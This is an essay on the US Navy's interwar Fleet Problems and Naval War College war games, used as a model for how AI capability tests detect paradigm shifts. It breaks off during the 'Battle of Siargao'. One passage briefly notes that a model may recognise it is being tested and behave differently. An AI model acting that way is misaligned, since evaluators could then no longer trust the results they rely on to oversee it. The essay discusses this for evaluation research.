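# Interwar Fleet Exercises as a Model for Detecting Paradigm-Shifting AI Capabilities

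## What were the Fleet Problems, and why compare them with tests of AI?

The Fleet Problems were 21 large exercises that the United States Navy held at sea between 1923 and 1940. In each one, a large part of the fleet split into opposing sides and fought a mock battle or campaign, often off Panama, in the Caribbean or around Hawaii. The first, in February and March 1923, involved 165 ships and nearly 40,000 men. In the same years, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played war games indoors, simulating battles and campaigns on a map or game floor with opposing sides and written rules.

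When the series began, the Navy owned one small experimental aircraft carrier and expected battleships to decide any naval war. By 1943 carriers were the core of its fleet. Historians disagree about what produced the change. Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010) examines the exercises one by one and calls them "the way the US Navy learned to fight World War II" (reprinted in StrategyPage's *Book Review*). Friedman's *Winning a Future War* (2017) instead gives much of the credit to the games at Newport.

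The argument is relevant to AI because developers and governments also have to use artificial tests to find out what a new technology can do before it does it in the real world. Friedman compares the interwar Navy's uncertainty about aircraft to today's uncertainty about cyber weapons. Extending this comparison to AI is an inference from two separate literatures, and few authors have made it directly.

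### A navy with little to go on

The Navy had fought its last conventional naval war against Spain in 1898, and nearly every ship and weapon of 1919 was newer than that war. In the First World War, its sailors mostly hunted submarines, often under British command. The First World War also left behind aircraft and long-range submarines whose potential, Friedman writes, was hard to estimate. Carriers had never fought each other, so officers had no such battles to study.

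The likely enemy was Japan. The bulk of the American fleet moved to the Pacific in 1919, since the German navy was gone and a new Japanese one was growing. War planners expected to cross the ocean past Japanese-held island chains, defeat the Japanese fleet and then blockade Japan, which depended on seaborne trade.

They had to plan this with a fleet that could not grow much. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and largely halted American battleship building. It held Japan's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 60 percent of the American figure. Congress also cut naval spending. An officer writing in 1925 for the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, complained of too little money, too little fuel and overfull schedules. He knew of a light cruiser that had spent two hours in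 formation during its year and a half in commission.

The fleet was centred on the battle line, the column of battleships whose gunfire was expected to decide a naval war. The reasoning was that it usually took a battleship to sink a battleship, so a navy should keep its battleships together and have more of them than the enemy. Friedman notes that officers widely accepted a formula for this, Lanchester's square law, which says that a fleet's fighting power grows with the square of its number of battleships. Ten equal ships against six, the treaty ratio, gives strengths of 100 and 36. The difference is 64, so if they fight until the smaller fleet is destroyed, the larger has the square root of 64, or eight ships, left. This calculation works only if battleship guns do the sinking, and it doesn't account for bombers that arrive from beyond the horizon.

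The Navy was best at measuring what the battle line needed. According to the same 1925 article, gunnery had the most standardized exercises, the best records, the most frequent tests and the most prestige, with seven to nine forms of practice for each type of vessel. Until recently, to call any other part of training equally important "was to verge upon heresy." Tactics, meaning how the different kinds of ship worked together, had lacked standard instructions, records and tests of efficiency. The author is a fairly good witness on this point because he wanted a longer training cycle and had nothing against gunnery.

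The carriers came into this fleet partly by accident. *Langley* was a converted collier, a ship built to carry coal, and served as an experimental platform. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* began as battlecruisers, a type of fast capital ship, and the treaty let the Navy finish them as carriers instead of scrapping them. Each displaced over 33,000 tons, carried more than 80 aircraft and could reach 33 knots, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*. They entered service only in late 1927. Together they used 66,000 tons of the American treaty allowance for carriers, which left 69,000 for all later ones, according to *Carrier Evolution IV*. Friedman thinks that no navy would have chosen to build carriers so large at the time. Without the treaty, the Navy would have had much less to test in the exercises of the following decade.

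Several offices shared the decision about what the Navy would do with such ships. The General Board, a panel of senior officers appointed by the Secretary of the Navy, set the broad requirements for new vessels. At its hearings, the senior member often asked how a proposed ship would function in a war with Japan. Independent bureaus with overlapping duties then designed and bought the equipment. The Bureau of Aeronautics, for example, chose the aircraft, while the Bureau of Ordnance supplied their weapons. The thesis *Institutionalizing aircraft procurement in the U.S. Navy, 1919-1925* (1999) relates that the Navy created the Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 under pressure from the aviation industry and others.

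The Naval War College advised the General Board and, until 1934, was part of the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the staff that ran the fleet. Rear Admiral William Sims reopened the college in 1919 and made war gaming the core of its course. Its classes never reached 100 students, but the whole Navy had fewer than 10,000 officers in 1936, and the War Plans Division in effect took only the college's graduates. According to Friedman, all but one of the admirals who commanded combat formations in 1941 had attended the college.

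### How a Fleet Problem ran

Mills writes in *The Fleet Problem Exercises* that preparation took months and sometimes a year, and that the fleet's leaders relied on the War College both to design a problem and to assess it. The planners began with a scenario that set out who was at war, where, and what each side had to achieve, and they gave each side a colour. In American war plans, Blue meant the United States, Orange Japan, Red Britain and Black Germany, though the Naval History and Heritage Command points out that in some games the colours were only labels for two opponents. The geography could also be fictional. The Caribbean sometimes served as the western Pacific, with the Panama Canal representing Manila.

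Many of the forces were also "constructive", meaning imaginary units represented by real ones. A review of Nofi's book at The Tides of History gives the example of four destroyers counting as twenty, and *Langley*, with her few aircraft, often stood for a much larger carrier. In the first Fleet Problem, two battleships played carriers. One aircraft, representing a squadron of fifteen, took off from the battleship *Oklahoma* and dropped ten miniature bombs, and the spillway of the Gatun Dam, on which the Panama Canal depends, counted as destroyed. The flight showed that an aircraft could reach the dam, but what fifteen would have hit was only assumed. Officers saw this weakness early. In Fleet Problem IV, in 1924, almost 70 percent of Black's forces were constructive. Vice Admiral Newton McCully asked for such forces to be kept to a minimum, and no later problem relied on them so heavily.

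Once the problem began, it was free play, meaning that each side's commanders chose their own moves and either side could lose. Mills calls the scenarios "truly free-play" and adds that planners often gave Blue, the American side, forces so weak that it was likely to lose. In the third problem, one side used its freedom to send an intelligence officer ashore posing as a journalist, and he planted simulated bombs at fuel depots and at the controls of the canal.

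Friedman, however, describes the exercises as partly scripted. Steaming a fleet was expensive, and an exercise in which the two sides never met did not train anyone for battle, so the planners had to bring them into contact. Both descriptions hold, because the commanders chose their own moves but the planners set the starting conditions. In Fleet Problem V, in 1925, the main fleets never found each other, so the planners started the next two problems with the fleets close together. This produced battles but gave up a chance to learn how hard it is to find an enemy in an ocean.

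The opposing sides did not fire live shells at each other, so umpires ruled on what each attack had achieved. Ships signalled their gunfire with pyrotechnics or searchlights, and later fired dummy torpedoes. The procedure by which an umpire, or a judge in an AI evaluation, reaches such a decision is called adjudication. Exercises with the Army had an official code, *Regulations, Maneuver Rules, and Umpire Instructions for Joint Army and Navy Exercises*, with separate paragraphs on the simulation of fire, communication between umpires and umpires' decisions. Umpires had well-understood mathematics for battleship guns but not for aircraft and submarines, so their rulings on the newest weapons were based on the least evidence. StrategyPage's review describes advocates of aircraft and submarines arguing fiercely for higher hit probabilities.

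After each exercise, officers held a critique, a review in which they argued over what had happened and why. It usually lasted several days and could draw hundreds of officers. Newspapers covered the exercises, and naval leaders presented conclusions to Congress. Mills counts this outside attention among the reasons the exercises had an effect. It also meant that a result could help or hurt somebody's budget.

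The games at Newport were part of this cycle. The college based its rules on reports of how ships and aircraft had performed at sea, and its graduates took what they had learned from the games back to the fleet and the war planners. In March 1927, while the fleet fought Fleet Problem VII in the Caribbean, the college played the same scenario indoors, and some weeks later officers compared the results at Newport. This kind of exchange can catch errors in either the exercises or the games, but it can also reinforce a bad assumption, since the college may turn an umpire's guess at sea into a rule and the fleet may then mistake that rule for a finding.

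### Capability tests for AI models

An AI capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The testers choose tasks that represent the ability they want to measure, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a laboratory procedure. They run the model on those tasks, score the results, and compare the score with that of earlier models or human experts, or with a threshold set in advance. A program can do the scoring, for example by checking whether the model's code works, or a person or second model can assess the results.

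A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance from it. They can give it tools, reword the instructions, train it further for the task or let it try a hundred times. Success under these conditions shows that the ability exists, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find a way to bring it out.

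*Langley* offers a naval parallel, though nobody at the time would have described it this way. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, her crew under Captain Joseph Reeves changed how they loaded the flight deck and sped up flight operations, over the objections of some experienced aviators who thought it dangerous. She went from an experiment to something closer to a fighting ship. By 1930 the same hull could be seen with 24 aircraft on deck, which Friedman says was far more than she had originally carried. A test of her capability before Reeves arrived would have measured only what she could do under the old routine.

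The parallel has limits. Many AI evaluations set fixed tasks, with no opponent trying to win. Unlike a ship, a model may also recognize or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. The officers in a Fleet Problem knew it was an exercise too, but everyone who read their reports knew this and could take it into account.

### A jump in the score, or a worse score

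Capability discontinuities and paradigm-shifting capabilities are two kinds of surprise that are easy to confuse. A capability discontinuity is a rise in what a system can do that is much faster than the earlier trend would predict. For example, if a new fire-control device had doubled the fleet's hits in a single year, the ordinary gunnery tests would have caught the change at once. A paradigm-shifting capability makes the existing measures of strength a poor guide to who would win or what is possible. The carrier did this by making the fleet's gunnery score a poorer guide to victory without raising the score itself.

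Either surprise can happen without the other. Carrier aircraft improved quickly but over many years, and no single leap made the difference. According to Friedman, by the 1930s the General Board was asking when, not whether, aircraft would supersede battleships, and as late as 1939 it was far from obvious that aircraft could sink a modern battleship in the open sea. Aircraft could even improve the gunnery score by watching where shells fell and correcting the aim. According to Mills, conservative officers thought aircraft were better used for this spotting or for defence. Judging aircraft by their contribution to gunfire was a sound test, and it correctly showed that they were a useful accessory, but it missed their potential to supersede battleships.

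A comparable hypothetical case in AI would be a model that can work unattended for a week, which its predecessor could not, but scores only slightly higher on exam questions.

The question for both fleets and AI models is when a test reveals a change of this sort and when it confirms what its designers already believe. A fleet exercise in 1915, before the Fleet Problems began, was an example of the second outcome. *An Object Lesson to the Country* (Peeks, 2021) describes how its planners built an unrealistic scenario to embarrass the Secretary of the Navy and force the government to expand the fleet. The Fleet Problems were more honest, since commanders could surprise the planners and Blue could lose. Even so, people with views about battleships and aircraft chose the scenarios, wrote the rules and argued over the results. When *Saratoga*'s aircraft raided the Panama Canal in January 1929,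 the admiral who had approved the raid thought it was worth losing the ship, while the commander of the whole fleet worried about how much danger she had been in.

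## What did the exercises at sea reveal about the aircraft carrier?

A distinction that Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell drew three years later helps in judging the argument over *Saratoga*'s raid. In February 1932 Yarnell led the carriers in a mock attack on Hawaii. In his report, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), he wrote that a peacetime exercise does demonstrate time, movement, equipment and the endurance of crews, but "damage to targets is not demonstrated," so umpires had to assign it. A Fleet Problem could therefore show that a carrier could put 70 aircraft over the Panama Canal at dawn, but not what their bombs would do to the locks.

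Yarnell wrote about his raid within three weeks of it. For most of the other exercises, the main account is MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*, a 1962 article in the Navy's aviation magazine. It drew on an official monograph by the naval historian James Grimes, who had used the fleet's own reports. Popular retellings are less reliable, and some describe attacks that the commanders never reported.

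### Exercises with hardly any carriers

After *Oklahoma*'s lone aircraft "destroyed" the Gatun spillway in the first Fleet Problem, the official report called for stronger air defences at the canal and rapid completion of real carriers. Aviation played little part in the next three problems. According to MacDonald, *Langley* first joined the series in the fifth, off California in March 1925.

*Langley* did little in the exercise. Her aircraft scouted every day as the Black fleet steamed towards Guadalupe Island, never more than ten at a time, and none of them found the enemy. She earned a "well done" for launching ten planes in 13 minutes. Her most important task, a flight over the anchorage before the fleet went in, was due to start at 0530 on the last morning, but the chief observer ended the exercise at 0508. Afterwards, the commander of the U.S. Fleet still asked the Navy to finish *Saratoga*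 and *Lexington* as quickly as possible, and to develop tougher aircraft with a longer range. In Yarnell's terms, *Langley* had demonstrated that a ship could keep flying aircraft day after day on a campaign, but not what those aircraft could do to an enemy.

*Langley*'s 1927 raid on the Panama Canal is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Later accounts credit her with a successful air attack on the canal during Fleet Problem VII, after which the commanders of the fleet and the Army garrison jointly asked for better air defences. But MacDonald, following Grimes, places the canal attacks in a joint exercise with the Army just before the Fleet Problem. In each of the two attacks on the Miraflores Locks, one aircraft took off and represented the whole attacking force, which he writes was "not considered an effective test." The only tasks he mentions for *Langley* in that exercise are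 protecting the battleships from Army planes and spotting submarines.

In Fleet Problem VII, *Langley* helped Blue escort a large, slow convoy across the Caribbean. It kept a patrol over the ships but ended the patrol hours before 25 land-based aircraft attacked. The problem had officially ended by the time they arrived, but observers still counted the attack as a success. A carrier has to turn into the wind to launch aircraft, so it cannot always hold its place in a formation. Officers concluded that carriers needed more room to manoeuvre, and the commander of the air squadrons asked for complete freedom in using the carriers' aircraft. Bad weather limited flying to scouting in the following year's problem, so the fleet could not explore these ideas further.

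### Fleet Problem IX, step by step

The ninth problem, in January 1929, was the first to include both large carriers, one on each side. Blue had to hold the canal until a second Blue force could come through from the Atlantic, and Black had to wreck the canal before then. Blue had *Lexington*, 145 naval aircraft and the help of 37 Army planes. Black, under Admiral William Pratt, had *Saratoga*. *Langley* was meant to join *Saratoga* but broke down, so a single amphibian aircraft on the support ship *Aroostook* represented *Langley*'s 24 planes. According to MacDonald, the actual planes moved to *Saratoga*, so the exercise in effect counted them twice.

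Pratt started from Magdalena Bay in Mexico, 2,750 nautical miles from Panama. He planned to take his whole striking force south towards the Galápagos Islands and then north to the canal, but the budget did not allow enough fuel for all his destroyers to make the detour. Joseph Reeves, now a rear admiral in command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft, had studied and taught at Newport before he went into aviation. He proposed that *Saratoga* make the detour with only the cruiser *Omaha*, run in at high speed and launch in time for her aircraft to arrive just after dawn. Pratt agreed. This was the Navy's first experiment with an independent carrier force, and it was done partly to save fuel. The admiral aboard *Omaha* outranked Reeves but gave him the command because this was mainly an air mission.

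The Blue commander, Vice Admiral Montgomery Taylor, guessed Pratt's intentions well. He spread out his cruisers and most of his destroyers to find Black at least two days before it came within flying range, and he kept *Lexington* with his battleships to protect her. But on 25 January, *Lexington* was launching a strike based on a wrong position report when Black's battleships emerged from a squall 15 miles away and opened fire. The umpires let her stay in the exercise but cut her speed to 18 knots.

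Blue ships also spotted the raiders. A destroyer sent a contact message before *Saratoga* "sank" it with her guns, and the cruiser *Detroit* lost a gun duel with *Saratoga* that evening. *Saratoga*'s escort, *Omaha*, was running low on fuel, so *Detroit* changed sides to replace her, but kept reporting to Taylor, against the rules. Taylor knew that a carrier was coming and sent *Lexington* after her, but at 18 knots *Lexington* could not get close enough to stop her.

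*Saratoga* began launching her aircraft at 0548 on 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal. Their short range had forced Reeves to come that close. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts 70 aircraft in the strike, other accounts give 69, and the news magazine Time reported 45. The aircraft reached the Miraflores and Pedro Miguel locks at about 0700 and achieved complete surprise. The Army had a few fighters on patrol, and the Navy's fighters drove them off. The umpires declared the locks destroyed and the canal inoperable. Black lost no planes to enemy action, although several ran low on fuel and had to land and "surrender". One pilot, Lieutenant James Carrington, left physical evidence that his aircraft had been there by dropping a weighted letter to his wife beside the locks. The men who picked it up forwarded it to California.

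On the Atlantic side, *Aroostook*'s amphibian took off alone at 0617 and "bombed" the Gatun Locks, the spillway and the Coco Solo air base without opposition. The pilot then landed and told the astonished defenders what he had done. Taylor had not told the base or the Army that the amphibian represented a carrier's squadrons, so neither knew there was an attack to oppose. The flight provides the same kind of evidence as *Oklahoma*'s in 1923.

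*Saratoga*'s navigation was off, and she then met three Blue battleships at short range in fog instead of her own side's battleships. The umpires ruled her sunk. A Blue submarine then fired four torpedoes at her from 1,200 yards. The chief observer had lifted the speed limit on *Lexington* at 0525, and *Lexington*'s aircraft arrived to attack while *Saratoga*'s were landing. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts two sinkings, by the battleships and the submarine, while MacDonald counts the air attack as a third. *Saratoga* carried on anyway, and later fought *Lexington* with 8-inch guns from about nine miles away. The next morning Blue's own planes bombed *Lexington* by mistake, because the sister ships looked alike and were operating within 12 miles of each other.

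### Was the raid worth a carrier?

Admiral Henry Wiley, the fleet's commander, devoted half of his report to aviation and worried about the danger to both carriers. He and Pratt had watched the same events and did not dispute what had happened, but Pratt still thought the raid was worth the loss of *Saratoga*.

Pratt's view depends a good deal on the target. With the canal closed, Blue's second force would have had to sail round Cape Horn, as *Time* pointed out, and sinking *Saratoga* afterwards would not have reopened the locks. Losing a carrier would matter more in a campaign against a fleet, because the enemy would be back the next day and the Navy had only two large carriers. Wiley had also seen battleships catch both of them within two days. A supporter of Reeves could answer that *Lexington* was near the battle only because Taylor had tied her to his battleships, and that more independence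 would have made her safer. But *Saratoga* was operating independently when she ran into battleships in the fog.

By Yarnell's test, much of Pratt's case was sound. The detour, the launch in the dark, the arrival on time and the failure of the defence all actually happened. The damage to the locks and the sinkings were estimates. Umpires could judge gunfire better than bombing, so the evidence that carriers were vulnerable was in one respect stronger than the evidence that they were powerful. Even so, the raid was a sign of a paradigm-shifting capability, because Black achieved its main objective without its battle line, which no one could have predicted from gunnery scores.

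People outside the Navy drew other lessons from the exercise. Time magazine described it as a boost for the cruiser programme then before Congress and for a second canal, through Nicaragua. While the exercise was still under way, Senator Edge of New Jersey went on the radio to urge a survey of the canal route.

The exercises quickly changed how the Navy organised its fleet. MacDonald writes that the fleet's organisation first included a tactical unit built around a carrier in the 1930 manoeuvres. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The First Test of an Independent Carrier Task Force* (2019) concludes that fast carriers with large air groups had the potential to make devastating attacks from over the horizon, but that operating them independently still posed challenges.

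### Carrier against carrier

The next two problems tested the new units in the Caribbean. *Last of the Fleet Problems*, MacDonald's sequel to his first article, describes Fleet Problem X, in March 1930, as a contest between *Saratoga* and *Langley* on the Blue side and *Lexington* on the Black. Blue's commander kept his carrier aircraft on deck for two days, first because he expected to meet Black before dark and then because of the weather. Black searched anyway, and on the second day *Lexington* launched fighters and scouts every three hours for twelve hours. The two sides did not make contact until the fifth day, when *Lexington*'s aircraft struck first. They damaged *Saratoga*'s flight deck, then finished her off before her crew could move her planes to the usable end. Two more flights, of 15 and 12 aircraft, put *Langley*'s deck out of action. Neither Blue carrier took part in the main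 battle.

The same air group did less damage to Blue's battleships. *West Virginia* lost two anti-aircraft guns, *New Mexico* lost four guns and an observation plane, and *California* suffered some casualties and lost 15 percent of her main battery fire. These rulings imply that the umpires thought aircraft could ruin a flight deck in minutes but do only minor damage to a battleship. Because the searching was real, officers could reasonably learn from the exercise that the carrier that found the other first would win the air battle. But whether aircraft could also decide the battle between the fleets depended on the umpires' assumptions. *Time* reported that only the official umpire, Rear Admiral Thomas Magruder, could name the winner.

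Officers found that the scout planes lacked range and could not bomb an enemy carrier once they had found it. After Fleet Problem XI, a month later, they asked for larger scouting squadrons of 18 planes and for a new scout with a much longer range. They also recommended semi-permanent groups, each with one large carrier, a division of cruisers and a division of destroyers, which would train together often. The escorts would then know their work before a battle began, an improvement on Reeves's improvised pairing of *Saratoga* and *Omaha*.

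By November 1930 a professional journal had published the idea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Aspects Carrier and Cruiser Design* (1930) listed an air offensive against the enemy's main body as the first of three jobs for carriers, ahead of scouting and supporting the surface fleet. A carrier on such an offensive would operate largely independently of its own main body. The article also recommended heavy guns for the carrier, or accompanying cruisers that had them, which suggests that its author expected more encounters like *Saratoga*'s in the fog.

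Fleet Problem XII, in 1931, came close to directly testing whether aircraft could replace battleships. It matched a fleet strong in aircraft and weak in battleships against a fleet with the opposite balance. The carrier groups attacked an invasion force but did not stop it from landing. Officers concluded that a carrier needed an escort of at least two cruisers and two destroyers fast enough to keep up with it, and that the group's commander should sail in the carrier so that he understood its work.

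### The mock raid on Hawaii

Grand Joint Exercise 4, in February 1932, was a joint exercise with the Army rather than a Fleet Problem. The Joint Board, a committee of senior officers from both services, drew up the scenario, and the two departments approved it in April 1931, according to the U.S. Navy's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (1931). Black had captured Oahu, and Blue had to take it back. A Black fleet was unlikely to interfere under the scenario, so Yarnell faced only submarines, a few small ships and shore-based aircraft. The defenders expected an attack on Pearl Harbor, and according to Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* they sent patrols to guard the coast against a surprise landing.

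Yarnell went ahead of the invasion force with both carriers and seven destroyers. Early on Sunday, 7 February, he launched 150 aircraft from about forty miles off the northern tip of Oahu, into a 35-knot wind over a rough sea. They attacked Wheeler Field, Luke Field on Ford Island in the middle of Pearl Harbor, several smaller airfields and the Army's Schofield Barracks. Opposition was slight, and all the aircraft returned. However, several squadrons found dummy planes at Luke Field and machine-gunned some of them, and the bombers struck an ammunition depot after the Army had moved the ammunition.

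The raid's simulated losses were greater. Yarnell's report lists 26 aircraft as lost to enemy action, and the umpire assessed 19 percent damage to *Saratoga* from a submarine's torpedoes. The strong wind had made the submarine's attack easier, since the carriers had to slow to between six and ten knots while they launched and recovered planes. Yarnell raided again on 9 and 10 February. After the third raid the umpires ruled that a 2,000-pound bomb had put *Saratoga*'s flight deck permanently out of commission. That evening the chief umpire cut the Blue air force, which had begun the day with 126 available aircraft, to three fighters, 24 scouts and 25 bombers. When the troops landed on 12 February, three fighters were left to cover them.

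*Foreshadow in the Pacific* (Reilly, 2021), an article for the Army War College, judges that the umpires imposed heavy losses on the attackers while minimising the damage on shore. Yarnell thought so too. He estimated that the first raid would have ruined Ford Island as a base for servicing aircraft and destroyed two-thirds of the eight heavy bombers at another field, and that the three raids together would have won undisputed control of the air. He was assessing the performance of carriers he had commanded, and he admitted that any such lesson rested on "estimate and opinion." His stated grounds included the number of bombs on each target, the results of target practice and experience from the World War.

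Yarnell's reputation as the man who foresaw Pearl Harbor does not fit his conclusions very well. He had just shown in the exercise that carriers could surprise Oahu, but he did not expect anyone to try it in war. He wrote that a shore-based air force that dispersed its planes was extremely difficult to attack, and he doubted that any nation would ever have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences when it had other means. He thought an enemy would more probably base aircraft on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range.

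Later writers embellished the story. American Heritage's *Early Warning* says that Yarnell's aircraft also hit ships in the anchorage and Army headquarters at Fort Shafter, and that the defenders persuaded the umpires to rule that anti-aircraft fire had hit 45 planes. Yarnell's report records no attack on ships in the harbour and dates the bombing of Fort Shafter to 10 February. The website We Are The Mighty says that the raiders "destroyed" every battleship with bags of flour, and that the referees declared Yarnell the winner before reversing themselves. But even American Heritage puts the defenders' battleships at sea that morning.

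American Heritage also reports that the umpires left the Sunday raid out of their final report and doubted that carriers could attack a well-defended Oahu without damage and great losses. Yarnell's figures partly support this doubt. By the umpires' count, he lost 74 aircraft on the day of his third raid, nearly three times as many as in the surprise attack. But a judgment about several days of raids is weak evidence about a single dawn attack, and the umpires do not seem to have distinguished between the two.

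Yarnell recommended that a raiding force include only ships that the fleet could spare from later operations, with other carriers in reserve to support the landing. He also wanted more carriers, and more light ships to protect the raiders. He wrote that most tactical exercises ended after one flight, which made them "apt to be most misleading", because the shortage of carriers became obvious only when flying had to continue.

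Yarnell repeated the complaint after Fleet Problem XIII, held off the West Coast the next month. Each side had one carrier and made destroying the other's carrier its main aim, which Yarnell said had happened in every such problem. Aircraft also found and "sank" four of the five submarines that one side sent out to scout. According to MacDonald, Yarnell pleaded again a year later for three more carriers of 18,000 tons, which the treaties would have allowed.

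### The last eight years

The exercises of the mid-1930s revealed less about carriers. The chief lesson of Fleet Problem XV, in 1934, was that carrier planes needed heavier bombs. At the critique, the fleet's commander said that at least three-quarters of them should be able to carry 500- and 1,000-pound bombs, since planes with 100-pound bombs were of little use against an enemy with heavier ones. Yarnell's fighters had earlier attacked the hangars on Oahu with 116-pound bombs. According to MacDonald, the problems of 1935 and 1936 produced no important lessons about carriers, although *Ranger*, a smaller ship and the first new carrier since 1927, had joined the fleet.

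In 1937, eight years after *Saratoga*'s run to Panama, admirals were still arguing about whether a carrier should leave the main body. In Fleet Problem XVIII, Black's air commander insisted that a carrier tied to a slow formation was certain to be destroyed. He said that once an enemy carrier came within striking distance, the fleet would not be safe until that carrier or her squadrons were gone. His superior kept the carriers with the main body and defended the decision afterwards. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* rejects the idea that the carrier's rise was "a story of linear progress," and this dispute supports that view. The groups of 1930 had shown the Navy how to use carriers independently, but an admiral who disliked the idea could still ignore it.

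Fleet Problem XIX, in 1938, repeated the raid on Hawaii. *Saratoga*'s aircraft bombed the Fleet Air Base at Pearl Harbor, Hickam and Wheeler Fields and a radio station, then returned to the ship. In another phase, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* raided Mare Island and Alameda, near San Francisco, without opposition. Grimes concluded that a coastline would be hard to defend against fast carriers with strong escorts. The exercise also showed that carriers could be vulnerable, as long-range patrol planes from San Diego had eliminated *Lexington* in the first phase. As in 1932, the recorded targets on Oahu were bases, not ships, so neither Oahu raid tested what aircraft would do to a fleet at anchor.

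*Yorktown* and *Enterprise* joined the exercises for Fleet Problem XX in 1939, and reports from that year describe carrier operations as more efficient than ever. Accounts of the last Fleet Problem, in 1940, differ in emphasis. In a recollection published on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, a dive-bomber pilot describes the carrier task forces as a long-distance striking force that acted independently of the battleships. MacDonald reports that officers were still debating how much latitude a carrier's commander should have, and that *Yorktown*'s captain asked for broad directives instead of detailed orders. Both accounts may be right, since a carrier could operate far from the battleships and still need an admiral's permission to act.

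The 1940 exercises also produced some unwelcome results for aviators. Low-level horizontal bombing was unlikely to succeed, particularly against a ship that had no other enemy to fight. Patrol planes were very good at tracking ships from high altitude but proved vulnerable when they attacked them. A minor exercise between the two main parts showed that the Army and Navy needed to cooperate much better in defending Hawaii.

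## What could the war games at Newport show that ships at sea could not?

Yarnell complained that most exercises ended after a single flight, but each class at the Naval War College played a "big game" that lasted a month and usually simulated a campaign across the Pacific. The games used no fuel, and players could order the massed night attacks that the fleet avoided at sea because they were too dangerous.

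Friedman argues that war games made the Naval War College the Navy's laboratory. An exercise tested the aircraft the Navy owned that year, in the numbers it could afford. A game could include more carriers and more aircraft, with fewer faults than existing ones. Exercises also usually led up to one battle between the main fleets. In a game, players first had to get their fleet across the ocean, past island airfields and submarines, and then fight with whatever they had left.

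American students played the Japanese side in these games, and they were trying to win. The Fleet Problems had free play as well, but a long game gave the enemy many more choices, such as whether to invade the Philippines at all. In *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion, Friedman contrasts these games with British and, he suspects, Japanese practice, in which officers acted out their own plan and then asked what might go wrong.

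Work at Newport was also private. The Japanese navy listened to the radio traffic of the Fleet Problems and sometimes worked out parts of the American war plans from it. At the college, the head of research could write in 1931 that the Navy should game and plan a war alongside Britain against Japan, when most Americans rejected any peacetime alliance.

Many AI capability evaluations resemble the fleet exercises more than the war games, because they measure the model testers already have. A test in the Newport style would assume a better model, or thousands of copies of it, and have people play out the consequences against an opponent. Friedman does not draw this parallel, which is an inference from the naval record.

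### How the rules turned bombs into results

A war game needs a rule for everything that a real ship would simply do, such as landing an aircraft. It also needs rules for damage, which exercises at sea could not demonstrate. Admiral Sims ordered much more detailed rules in 1919. The rule book grew from about 20 small pages before 1914 to between 100 and 150 larger ones. Damage was counted in penetrating hits from a 14-inch battleship gun. A large carrier had a "life" of twelve such hits, and a converted merchant ship had four and a half.

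In a tactical game, each move normally represented three minutes. The players wrote down what their forces would do, while screens kept them from seeing more than they would have seen at sea. The staff then measured the ranges, consulted tables and reduced each ship's remaining life.

The 1923 rules set times for aircraft operations as well as damage. A carrier needed six minutes to steady on a course into the wind before anything could land. A fighter could take off every 15 seconds, but aircraft could land only every two minutes, and each landing carried a 5 percent chance of wrecking the aircraft. Against a large ship, bombers flying at up to 1,500 feet needed two bombs for each hit, and those at up to 12,000 feet needed ten. Two 100-pound bombs would destroy a carrier's flight deck. A ship could therefore become useless as a carrier with nearly all of its life left.

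In air combat, the umpire applied Lanchester's square law, which officers also used for battleships. Suppose 50 fighters met 40 torpedo bombers. In a large fight, about a tenth of all the aircraft fell every nine minutes, so this fight's first round would have nine losses to divide. The umpire split them in the ratio of the squares of the two sides' numbers, 25 to 16, with the weaker side taking the larger share. After rounding up, the fighters lost four and the bombers six, which left 46 against 34 for the next round. The rule treated a torpedo bomber as the equal of a fighter, presumably because it had a rear-firing gun.

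Since nobody had fought such a battle, the college had to take its numbers from whatever sources it could find. Horwood and Price (2021), in *‘A Fundamental Weapon’*, report that Sims asked naval intelligence in 1921 for the latest British experiments with torpedo bombers and received a secret Admiralty history of the subject. The college used such information to keep its games up to date, and Horwood and Price take this as a sign that the navy was willing to learn. But Sims was not neutral about aircraft. In February 1921 he suggested to a congressional committee that the carrier might become "a capital ship more powerful than the battleship."

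The hit rates assumed for dive bombing, in which a pilot points the aircraft at the ship and releases the bomb at low altitude, show how reports from the fleet changed the rules. The 1929 rules gave a pilot who pulled out at 500 feet an 80 percent chance of hitting a large ship. The college cut this to 54 percent in 1931 and adopted a general figure of 40 percent in 1933. For the 1936 revision, it checked the rule against the annual gunnery exercises of 1929 to 1933, in which dive bombers had hit large targets 37.5 percent of the time, and then reduced that rate by a quarter, to 28 percent, to allow for the confusion of battle. A year later it was using 16 percent, and Friedman writes that even this proved rather optimistic in the war.

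Practice at sea thus corrected an exaggerated belief in a new weapon, though it took eight years. Other rules went uncorrected. The tables for anti-aircraft guns still overstated the guns' effectiveness even after target drones had survived bursts that should have destroyed them. Rear Admiral Ernest King, chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics, pointed out in 1935 that aircraft were the only naval weapon that war had not really tested, so the rules were based on opinion as well as experience.

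### The "Battle of Siargao"

In January and February 1924 the college played Tactical Problem III, the "Battle of Siargao". Blue held most of the Philippines and had to bring in a convoy of oil and other supplies from Guam, while Orange tried to stop it. Each side had a carrier. Blue's six battleships and 19 tankers also carried 62 fighters between them, which could take off from short platforms. The real Navy's only carrier was *Langley*, which started out with eight aircraft and did not officially join the fleet until the end of 1924.

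Nobody had designed the game to test carriers. Orange's main plan was a night torpedo attack on the convoy, and Friedman thinks probably none of the players was a pilot. But both commanders came to see that they needed control of the air to do anything else, so each went after the other's carrier. Orange sent out scouts to lure Blue's fighters away, which worked until Blue noticed that the scouts were unarmed. Orange's first strike, of twelve bombers, arrived just as Blue's carrier was turning into the wind to take in aircraft. Fighters that had been waiting to land joined the defence, and Blue shot down eight of the twelve bombers. A second strike also failed.

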